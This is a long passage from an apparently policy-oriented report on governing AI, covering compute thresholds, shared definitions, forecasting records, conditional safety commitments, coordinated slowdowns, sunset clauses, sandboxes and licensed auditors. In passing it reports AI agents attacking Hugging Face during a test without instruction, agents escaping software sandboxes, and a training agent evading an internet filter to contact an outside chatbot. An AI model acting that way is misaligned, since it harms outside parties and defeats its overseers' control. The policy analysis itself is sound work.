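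The bigger problem is that C doesn't include the extra computation a model can do while it answers. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a 1,000-token answer from the 405-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 × 10^14. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of working, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch estimated in 2023 that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could often perform as well if it used ten to a hundred times more computation per answer. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, might then perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25. DeepSeek showed something similar in January 2025 with R1, a version of V3 that it trained to reason at length before answering. By DeepSeek's own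 tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model at mathematics and programming, and the extra training was far too small to bring the total near the EU's threshold.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too unstable for thresholds like these to work. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as a first filter. A developer can estimate C before training starts and officials can check it fairly easily, so it is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler have the better case, as long as someone then examines those models and the law can also cover dangerous ones that the filter misses. Without revision, a threshold will catch too many harmless models and miss more of the dangerous ones each year.

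### Official vocabularies

Governments have also tried to agree on ordinary definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs, because chatbots had made it obvious that AI systems write and draw. The EU's AI Act follows the newer version closely. American law still uses the older definition, which predates ChatGPT, as the official meaning of "super intelligence".

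The OECD definition has been a modest success. A company that sells in several countries usually has to work out only once whether its product counts as AI. But the definition is deliberately broad and does not identify which systems are dangerous.

The OECD's work on incidents probably has more practical value. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one. In February 2025 it added a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Because the definition includes development and harm to property, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count, even though it happened during a test and injured nobody. Countries don't have to use the form, but if regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Tokyo all did, researchers could combine their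 reports and see whether such attacks were becoming more common.

The EU and the United States published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024. Shared definitions of terms such as "bias" and "adversarial attack" were meant to make it easier for officials to accept each other's tests. But the list isn't binding, and a single order can undo part of a glossary that takes years to build. American agencies now have orders to avoid the term in the list's title, and NIST, which writes much of the US government's technical guidance on AI, has posted a notice that it is changing its wording.

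### What readers do with fixed definitions

Climate science has tested the use of fixed, published definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tells its authors to write "likely" only for a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" for at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" for at least 99 per cent. "Very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent.

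David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC had intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Many made this mistake even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. They did better when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)". Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study across 24 countries.

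The key still helps report writers, because two authors who disagree about "likely" can argue over a number. It is much less help to readers, who bring their own meaning and rarely look anything up. Definitions of AI terms will probably work less well, because generality and autonomy have no common scale like the 0 to 100 per cent used for probability. The easiest improvement is to print the measure next to the word every time, which Budescu and colleagues tested. "A model that can do eight-hour programming tasks half the time" is clumsier than "near-AGI", but a senator is much less likely to misread it.

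### When vagueness helps

Precise terms can also make agreement harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 1995 that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and that forcing them to settle the theory can undo the agreement. The US and Chinese governments could plan their next meeting without deciding whether it was about AI or super intelligence. If either side had insisted on a common name, let alone a definition, there might have been no meeting.

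The 1992 UN climate convention committed nearly every country to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming was dangerous. Governments took until 2010 to settle on 2°C. The vague word let them set up annual meetings, national reports and a scientific process, which later helped to produce the number. But it also let them put off the hardest argument for 18 years while emissions rose. Vagueness is therefore acceptable when the aim is to start talks or collect information, but not in a rule meant to stop a particular act, because the parties will have the same argument later in court, after the damage is done.

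### Who writes the definition

Whoever defines a term in a rule often decides who has to obey it. OpenAI's board once had that power over Microsoft, and a White House science adviser now has first say over what American law might call super intelligence. Companies also have an interest in what the term covers. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said developers have every reason to call their products "super, hyper, superior and whatnot", according to The Week. But a company may prefer a more modest label when a grand one would bring its product under a stricter law.

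Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more democratic and participatory ways of deciding what machine intelligence should be for. Using such a process for every glossary would be slow, and most entries don't need it. Statisticians can settle what counts as one incident or two, much as they settle what counts as unemployment. A compute threshold is different, because raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 frees some companies from duties and leaves the public with less information about their models. Experts can tell legislators which models each threshold would cover, but choosing one means deciding how much risk is acceptable and who should pay to reduce it.

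## Can governments prepare before a capability arrives?

Legislators who set a threshold for AI models usually have existing models in mind. They could also decide how to respond to a capability that no model has yet. If a model later gained that capability, officials would already have done much of the work of describing it and choosing a response, and would mainly have to carry out the plan. The drawback is that legislators would be planning for something they can't yet examine.

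### What anticipatory governance involves

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, helped develop anticipatory governance while studying American nanotechnology policy. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he defines it as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He wants people to make better use of a technology's early period, when Collingridge thought they knew too little to act.

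The capacity Guston describes has three parts. Foresight means working out several plausible futures instead of relying on one. Engagement means asking the public what they want from a technology before companies and officials have decided. In 2008, for example, researchers including Guston brought together 74 people at six sites across the United States to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration means getting the results to people who make decisions, such as scientists planning an experiment or officials choosing what to fund.

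The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) covers similar ground and adds shared values, flexible regulation and international cooperation. Its advice on foresight is that governments should scan for early signs of important technologies, judge how much concern each deserves, and then assess its risks and possible futures with experts and the public. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes two uses of the framework so far: a toolkit for neurotechnology, and a tool for assessing health technologies that the OECD developed with the World Health Organization. Both may help officials ask better questions, but neither is evidence that a government has changed a decision as a result.

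Guston also answers critics who said that nanotechnology was too vague to govern in advance and that the public knew almost nothing about it. The second criticism applies much less to AI, because hundreds of millions of people have used it.

### From a scenario to a decision

Britain's Exercise Cygnus shows how much can go wrong between rehearsing a scenario and making decisions based on it. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 officials, health workers and emergency planners acted out the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons.

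The exercise led officials to draft an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which ministers adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020 when Covid-19 arrived. Parliament passed it within a week. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024), the health department had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. The government had moved many of the staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were for influenza and focused mostly on coping with the disease rather than stopping its spread.

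A government could draft emergency powers over AI in the same way. The US government had no such draft ready in June 2026, when it used export controls to get Anthropic's models taken offline. Cygnus also suggests that a rehearsal achieves little unless somebody keeps staff and money set aside to act on the findings when more urgent work turns up.

### Does foresight invent the future it studies?

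The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann objects to much of this kind of thinking in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that writers on nanotechnology often began a sentence with a remote possibility and ended it with a consequence that needed attention now. By then, readers had stopped asking whether the possibility would come true. One of his examples is the claim that if machines gain ever more agency, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible.

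Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce and that this wastes it on futures nobody has good reason to expect, while technologies already changing society get less scrutiny. By contrast, he says, people debating global warming first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Two of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. One comes from the minutes of a workshop, according to which paralysed patients using brain–computer interfaces had gone from communicating 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and might reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann was right to doubt this. In 2023, two American teams each reported on a paralysed patient with an implant. One patient communicated at 62 words a minute and the other at 78, at most about half the speed of conversation.

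His other example now looks less convincing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by about 2050 because nobody could rule it out, which Nordmann treated as a trick to shift the burden of proof. Less than twenty years later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to, and lawyers are arguing about who is responsible. A government that had dismissed the subject as incredible in 2007 would have been wrong to keep ignoring it, although the attack doesn't prove that human-level AI is close.

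Defenders of foresight can answer much of the objection by considering only plausible extensions of present systems, used in roughly the present economy and institutions. Researchers can then ask which features of a system would make a particular harm more likely, and what its developers could change, without having to predict how the world will turn out. For example, an AI agent that shops and books travel for its user could give even more power to a platform company that controls the agent. That is a reason to design agents that their users control, whether or not such agents become common.

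Transformative AI falls within this horizon only if it develops from systems like today's and arrives in a society much like today's. The first condition seems reasonable if it arrives in the next ten years or so. The second is more doubtful, since transformative AI would by definition change society. So a plan for its first months might be useful even if one for the following decade is worthless.

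Nordmann argues in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, that people can prepare without knowing the future at all. Firefighters train for a plane hitting a nuclear power plant because accidents of that general kind have happened before. By contrast, he says, energy planners who concentrated on new inventions failed to anticipate fracking, although the idea was old. This is good advice for AI governance too. After July 2026, officials don't need a forecast to rehearse what they would do if agents escaped from another test. But Nordmann's approach helps them less with the first accident of a new kind.

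### How accurate are forecasts of AI?

The record of AI forecasts is mixed, and the best-known forecasters have erred in both directions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions that a panel made in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and this one result is weak evidence on its own.

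An older and larger exercise supports the same conclusion, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions made in 2022 by 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The same forecasters overestimated climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

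People who follow AI closely were better at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
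| Real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did worse at predicting events outside the laboratory, which are mostly what governments need to know about. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" during 2025, and it did.

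The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, but the best score on repairing software faults in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, against a predicted 85. At 65 per cent of the original pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

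The group graded its own work. The average of the individual predictions is 75 per cent, but nearly half of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Even on the resulting lower figure, the scenario was wrong about the date by a year or two. That error matters less to a legislature than to an investor, because a legislature that takes three years to pass a law would have had to start at about the same time either way. A bigger worry is that the scenario's later events may never happen, and the grades for 2025 are little evidence either way.

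Simple trend lines deserve more attention than they usually get. In the 2022 exercise, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, although the median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Expert opinion can also depart far from the trend. In spring 2026, METR's 80 per cent time horizon was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. If it kept doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would do so by autumn 2027. The experts may be right, but officials who rely on the 2030 date should know that it implies a sharp slowdown.

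### Plans that don't depend on a date

A government can also make plans that depend less on accurate forecasts. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that public bodies should design arrangements that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. He hasn't tested his proposals, but a simple calculation shows why the approach could work.

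Suppose officials expect a serious danger when the time horizon reaches some length H, and begin preparing when it reaches one-eighth of H. The horizon then has to double three times to reach H, so if it doubles every d months, officials have 3d months to prepare.

| Doubling time | Time to prepare | Six-month measure | Fifteen-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | ready | ready |
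| 4 months | 12 months | ready | late |
| 89 days | about 9 months | ready | late |

Officials who choose the six-month measure can prepare without knowing which row is correct, as long as the measure is quick enough for the fastest plausible progress and the warning sign comes early enough. Acting on an earlier sign would leave time for slower measures, but at a doubling time of 89 days, an 18-month measure would have to begin when the horizon was about a seventieth of H. A warning that early would produce more false alarms, and if progress were slow, some of the preparation would go unused for years.

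The calculation assumes that danger rises with the time horizon, which is only roughly true for some risks and false for others. It also fails if a new method lets models jump past the warning level between two tests. Some preparations avoid both problems because they are useful however fast AI advances. Officials can train inspectors, agree on whom companies should call after an accident, and write down who may order a model offline. The value of retraining every clerical worker in the country depends much more on when the capability arrives.

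### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event occurs. Holden Karnofsky made the case for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They answer part of Nordmann's complaint, because people can agree on what to do without settling whether the condition will be met. Someone who thinks a capability will never arrive gives up little by promising to respond to it.

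A commitment needs four things:

1. Capability. The promise has to say what a model would be able to do. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which Epoch AI quotes, rated biological risk as "high" if, among other things, a model gave people with basic training in a relevant field "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat.
2. Test. Somebody has to find out whether a model can do it. Testers may miss a dangerous ability if they leave the model's safeguards on or give it poor tools.
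3. Trigger. The company or government has to decide which result counts. It should choose one somewhat below the real danger, because tests are inexact and the next model may be much better.
4. Measure. Everyone should know what happens next, who does it and when it ends. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI couldn't release a model until safeguards had brought its risk down to "medium".

A vague answer at any step weakens the rest. The phrase "meaningfully improved", for example, leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets the test results, which under company frameworks is usually the company itself.

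### How companies have kept their commitments

Companies have followed their commitments when doing so let them keep selling. As models got better at biology in 2025, OpenAI raised its rating to "high" and Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and both companies still released the models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the "critical" level of cyber capability for its GPT-6 Astra model. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later with the most advanced hacking abilities held back. Such measures may be entirely adequate, but they are little evidence of what a company would do if its promise required it to stop.

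A company can also delete the condition. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed, a group called the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. Nobody could settle the question, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy that had promised to pause development if the company couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment that lapses when competition gets intense won't bind a company when outsiders most need it to.

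OpenAI did stop some work in 2026, though mostly in response to accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models meant for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

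These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work within days. But OpenAI hadn't published in advance which event would trigger such a pause or what evidence would end it, so the pauses weren't fully conditional commitments. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that got round the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If OpenAI had published a trigger, outsiders could have checked whether it was keeping a promise or making a new decision each time.

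### Slowing the technology

Governments and companies could also close the gap by slowing AI down. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of four, they would grow 29-fold during a 39-month legislative process rather than 860-fold. Legislating twice as fast would have the same effect.

Short pauses do much less. If every company in the world stopped improving its models for two weeks, growth over the 39 months would fall by about 8 per cent. The pause would have to last four months to halve that growth. OpenAI's pauses may have been very useful for repairing its safeguards, but they gave legislators almost no extra time.

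In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, the doubling time could shrink while governments are still deciding how to respond. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

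Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The two positions are consistent if the company thinks a pause is worthwhile only when other companies join it. But competitors who agree to hold back products may break US antitrust law, so companies would probably want the government's permission first. Mark Zuckerberg has also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, since companies such as Meta can delay their own models when they find a problem.

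Competition makes any voluntary slowdown hard to sustain. The AI Futures Project estimated early in 2026 that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of the next. A company that paused for longer than that would lose its lead unless the others paused too. American politicians make the same argument about China, and President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The argument is strong against a long pause by one country, but weaker against a short one. It is also weaker against an American offer to slow down if China does too, because the United States could resume if China refused.

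A slowdown would also delay any benefits from AI. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if better models led to treatments that saved a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths. Nobody knows whether the next generation of models would lead to such treatments, or how much of the wait would be for clinical trials rather than better AI. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and hospitals and firms need years to make use of the models they already have, a few months without better ones would do relatively little harm. But people who accept that account also see less need for a slowdown.

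### Checking that anyone has slowed down

An agreement to slow down AI development would require each side to check on the other. The easiest things to check are physical. A large training run needs many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. But inspectors outside the building can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

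Yonadav Shavit suggested a technical solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors could later check that the snapshots on a sample of chips matched a run the developer had declared. They would also need to know where the chips were, since a country could train a model on chips it had never reported.

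This would catch large secret training runs more reliably than new ideas. Researchers can find more efficient methods with small experiments, and a company could save these up during a pause and use them all when it ended. The parties would therefore have to agree on what to slow. A limit on training computation is relatively easy to check but misses better methods. Limiting what models can do would address the concern more directly, but inspectors would have to test unreleased models inside the companies.

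Amodei's outside evaluators could do some of that work if companies let them see enough. But a rival government would probably not accept a report like METR's on Anthropic, from which the company redacted the most important evidence. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither announced that it would let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

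## Can rules be written to change with the technology?

Even a government that prepares well will put details into law that soon go out of date, such as a compute threshold or a list of tests. It can limit the damage through adaptive regulation, which means writing rules that specify in advance who may revise them, and how, as evidence arrives.

### Rules and standards

Legislators first have to decide how detailed to make a law. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. The two differ mainly in timing, as Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide afterwards what a standard required.

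A duty to contain AI agents could take either form:

- Rule: a developer may test an agent's hacking abilities only on computers with no connection to the internet.
- Standard: a developer must take reasonable care to stop its agents from reaching other people's computers.

An inspector could check whether a developer was following the rule by looking at the network. But the rule wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agent that got round an internet filter in September, because that happened during training, not in a hacking test. The standard covers both situations and would probably cover the next one too, though a developer can't be sure what counts as reasonable until a court decides.

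A precise rule costs more to write than a standard, because officials have to gather the information first, but it costs less to use, because each company doesn't have to work out what it requires. Suppose a rule costs a government $2 million more to write and saves each company $100,000 a year in legal advice. If 2,000 employers use AI to screen job applicants, a rule for them would recover the extra cost in about four days. If ten companies train the most capable models, a rule for them would take two years, and it may be out of date by then. On cost alone, precise rules suit common uses of AI and standards suit frontier developers.

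Standards give companies more leeway, though. Only the developer knows what a better precaution would have cost, so it can tell a court that the precaution was unaffordable. Legislators could reduce this problem by adding a few precise rules about what developers must record and report.

### Laws that expire

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law by a set date. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that American legislatures have used temporary laws since colonial times. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force Congress to debate and vote on the army regularly, in view of the public.

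Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that they let legislators who know little about a new risk act now and decide again once they know more. He thinks such laws should be normal in some areas of policy, including newly recognised risks.

Sunset periods in US states typically run from four to twelve years. Before the period ends, legislative staff or auditors usually review the law and recommend keeping it, changing it or letting it expire. Those periods are too long for rules tied to a level of AI capability. Even if AI time horizons double only every seven months, they grow more than a hundredfold in four years.

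Legislators probably also learn little from these reviews. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself.

The veto-player scale from earlier, on which AI laws run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), helps explain this. Suppose the permanent law is at 3 and, after a disaster, Congress passes a temporary law at 6. When the temporary law is about to expire, a president whose ideal is 4 will refuse to renew it, because the law will then return to 3, which is closer to his ideal than 6 is. He may refuse even if everyone agrees that the temporary law worked. If that law had been permanent, he couldn't have repealed it without Congress.

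A sunset clause therefore helps people who want fewer rules if it applies to a duty, and people who want more if it applies to an exemption. The FRONTIER Act would override state AI laws for only three years, so the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. But Congress can extend an exemption, as it has repeatedly done for private spaceflight.

Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others expire. In March 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the temporary parts of the Patriot Act, its main response to the September 2001 attacks. It had let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004.

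### Letting an agency change the details

Legislators can also keep a law permanent and let another body update the details. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as computing becomes more efficient. The Commission consults national experts and adopts a new text. The European Parliament and national governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law. By contrast, the Omnibus had to go through the full legislative process, which took eight months.

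The EU used a looser kind of delegation for the duties on general-purpose models. The Act states these duties in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. The EU can revise the code without amending the Act. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants. It came out in July 2025, two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

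Delegation may move the delay rather than remove it. The EU left the details of its high-risk rules to standards bodies, which missed their deadline. In the US, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to state clearly that an agency may change a threshold.

An agency that can update a rule may not do so. Wansley (2016) points out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that weighing a rule's costs and benefits can at best get the balance right for the day the agency issues the rule. Science and prices then change, but the agency has other priorities, and the companies it regulates may press it not to change the rule.

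### How often agencies revise their rules

The best evidence on whether agencies follow through is a survey of US regulation, *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010). It covers 32 federal initiatives that were supposed to revise existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified as "planned adaptation", meaning that the government had committed in advance to reconsidering a policy and had also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

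Over half of the programmes failed, either because McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they made no substantive changes to rules. In six cases an agency had promised to review its rules every two, three or five years, but there was no sign that any of these reviews had happened. Other programmes changed rules without learning anything new, or produced findings that led to no changes. The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its standards worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a standard.

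The survey was informal, and the researchers say it may have missed some successes. But it covered only initiatives reported as attempts to revise rules, so the record for ordinary rules is probably worse.

The Environmental Protection Agency's programme on air pollution is the most developed of the five successes. Congress requires the agency to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to recommend a new standard. The agency has often missed the deadline and started several reviews only after somebody sued. The reviews still changed policy a great deal. Early rules on soot covered particles of all sizes. When studies found that smaller particles did more harm, the agency switched to regulating those under 10 micrometres and later those under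 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform future reviews.

In aviation, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, but cannot make rules itself. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s had failed in flight and critics alleged that officials had resisted the Board's advice. By the time of the survey, the Board had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80 per cent of them.

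All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. When McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, they found that somebody outside the agency had usually imposed it. Agencies have some good reasons to prefer leaving rules alone. It is hard to make companies obey a rule that might soon disappear, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones.

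The aviation model looks more suitable for AI than a five-year cycle, because accidents and near misses would prompt revisions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published its own report and METR published a brief independent one. A permanent board with the legal power to demand a company's records could publish a report after every serious incident. It would help less with dangers that nobody has seen yet.

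### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision. (It is unrelated to the software sandboxes that AI agents have escaped from.) The company applies and agrees limits with the regulator, such as a maximum number of customers and an end date. The regulator may waive or adapt some rules during the trial. In principle, both sides learn from the trial, and the regulator can use what it learns to write better rules.

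Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the regulatory sandbox, and more than fifty countries have copied it for financial technology. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of whether sandboxes help fintech firms raise money. The British regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with similar ones that hadn't yet. Firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

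This is good evidence that the sandbox helped the firms. Access to capital was a sensible thing to measure, because an earlier version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), describes it as one of the main aims of sandboxes. But the study didn't measure whether customers lost less money or whether the regulator wrote better rules, and a sandbox could raise investment by making a firm look safer than it is.

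The EU's AI Act requires every member country to take part in at least one AI sandbox. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith escape fines, but they still have to compensate anyone they harm. A sandbox could work well for a hiring tool, because a trial with fifty employers limits how many applicants the tool can treat unfairly. But limiting the number of customers wouldn't protect outsiders from an agent that attacks them during a test.

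### Soft law in practice

Soft law is the easiest kind of rule to revise because no legislature has to vote on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI eighteen months later. But this also makes soft law vulnerable to political pressure. In July 2025, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

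Hard law can give soft law some force without writing its content into statute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. A developer can still choose weak practices, but it has to disclose them, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own framework. When experts improve a standard, developers have to explain what they do about the new version, even if legislators haven't amended the law.

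### Private auditors under public authority

Governments could also license private companies to do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and requires every AI developer to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find the best ways of meeting the target. If a regulator's clients miss it, the government can take away the regulator's licence. Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government can, and could change their methods without waiting for a new law.

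California considered something close to this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Under the first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year periods. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version replaced this system with a state commission on AI standards. According to BSA, a software trade association, amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the plan for the state to set minimum standards.

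The final version was much weaker. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the text. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must review its criteria regularly as technology changes. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

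A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't assess their own earlier work or use staff who were responsible for the same subject at the client within the previous twelve months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, as saying that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework".

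BSA called the plan for designated auditors premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. It also reports that OpenAI supported both bills.

AB 1405 gave the state until January 2029 to set up its register, and SB 813 gave it until January 2028 to publish its criteria. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an order that brought both dates forward to 2027. He could do this without the legislature because the laws set only the latest permitted dates. He also asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" that the state could verify.

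California now regulates who may sell AI audits but doesn't require anyone to buy them. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to hire independent auditors, so its law may create much of the demand for audits.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, overseen by a federal agency, that American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. It writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes him as saying that passing the tests could become a condition of selling in the United States once the tests had proved "effective and robust". The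 body could also slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

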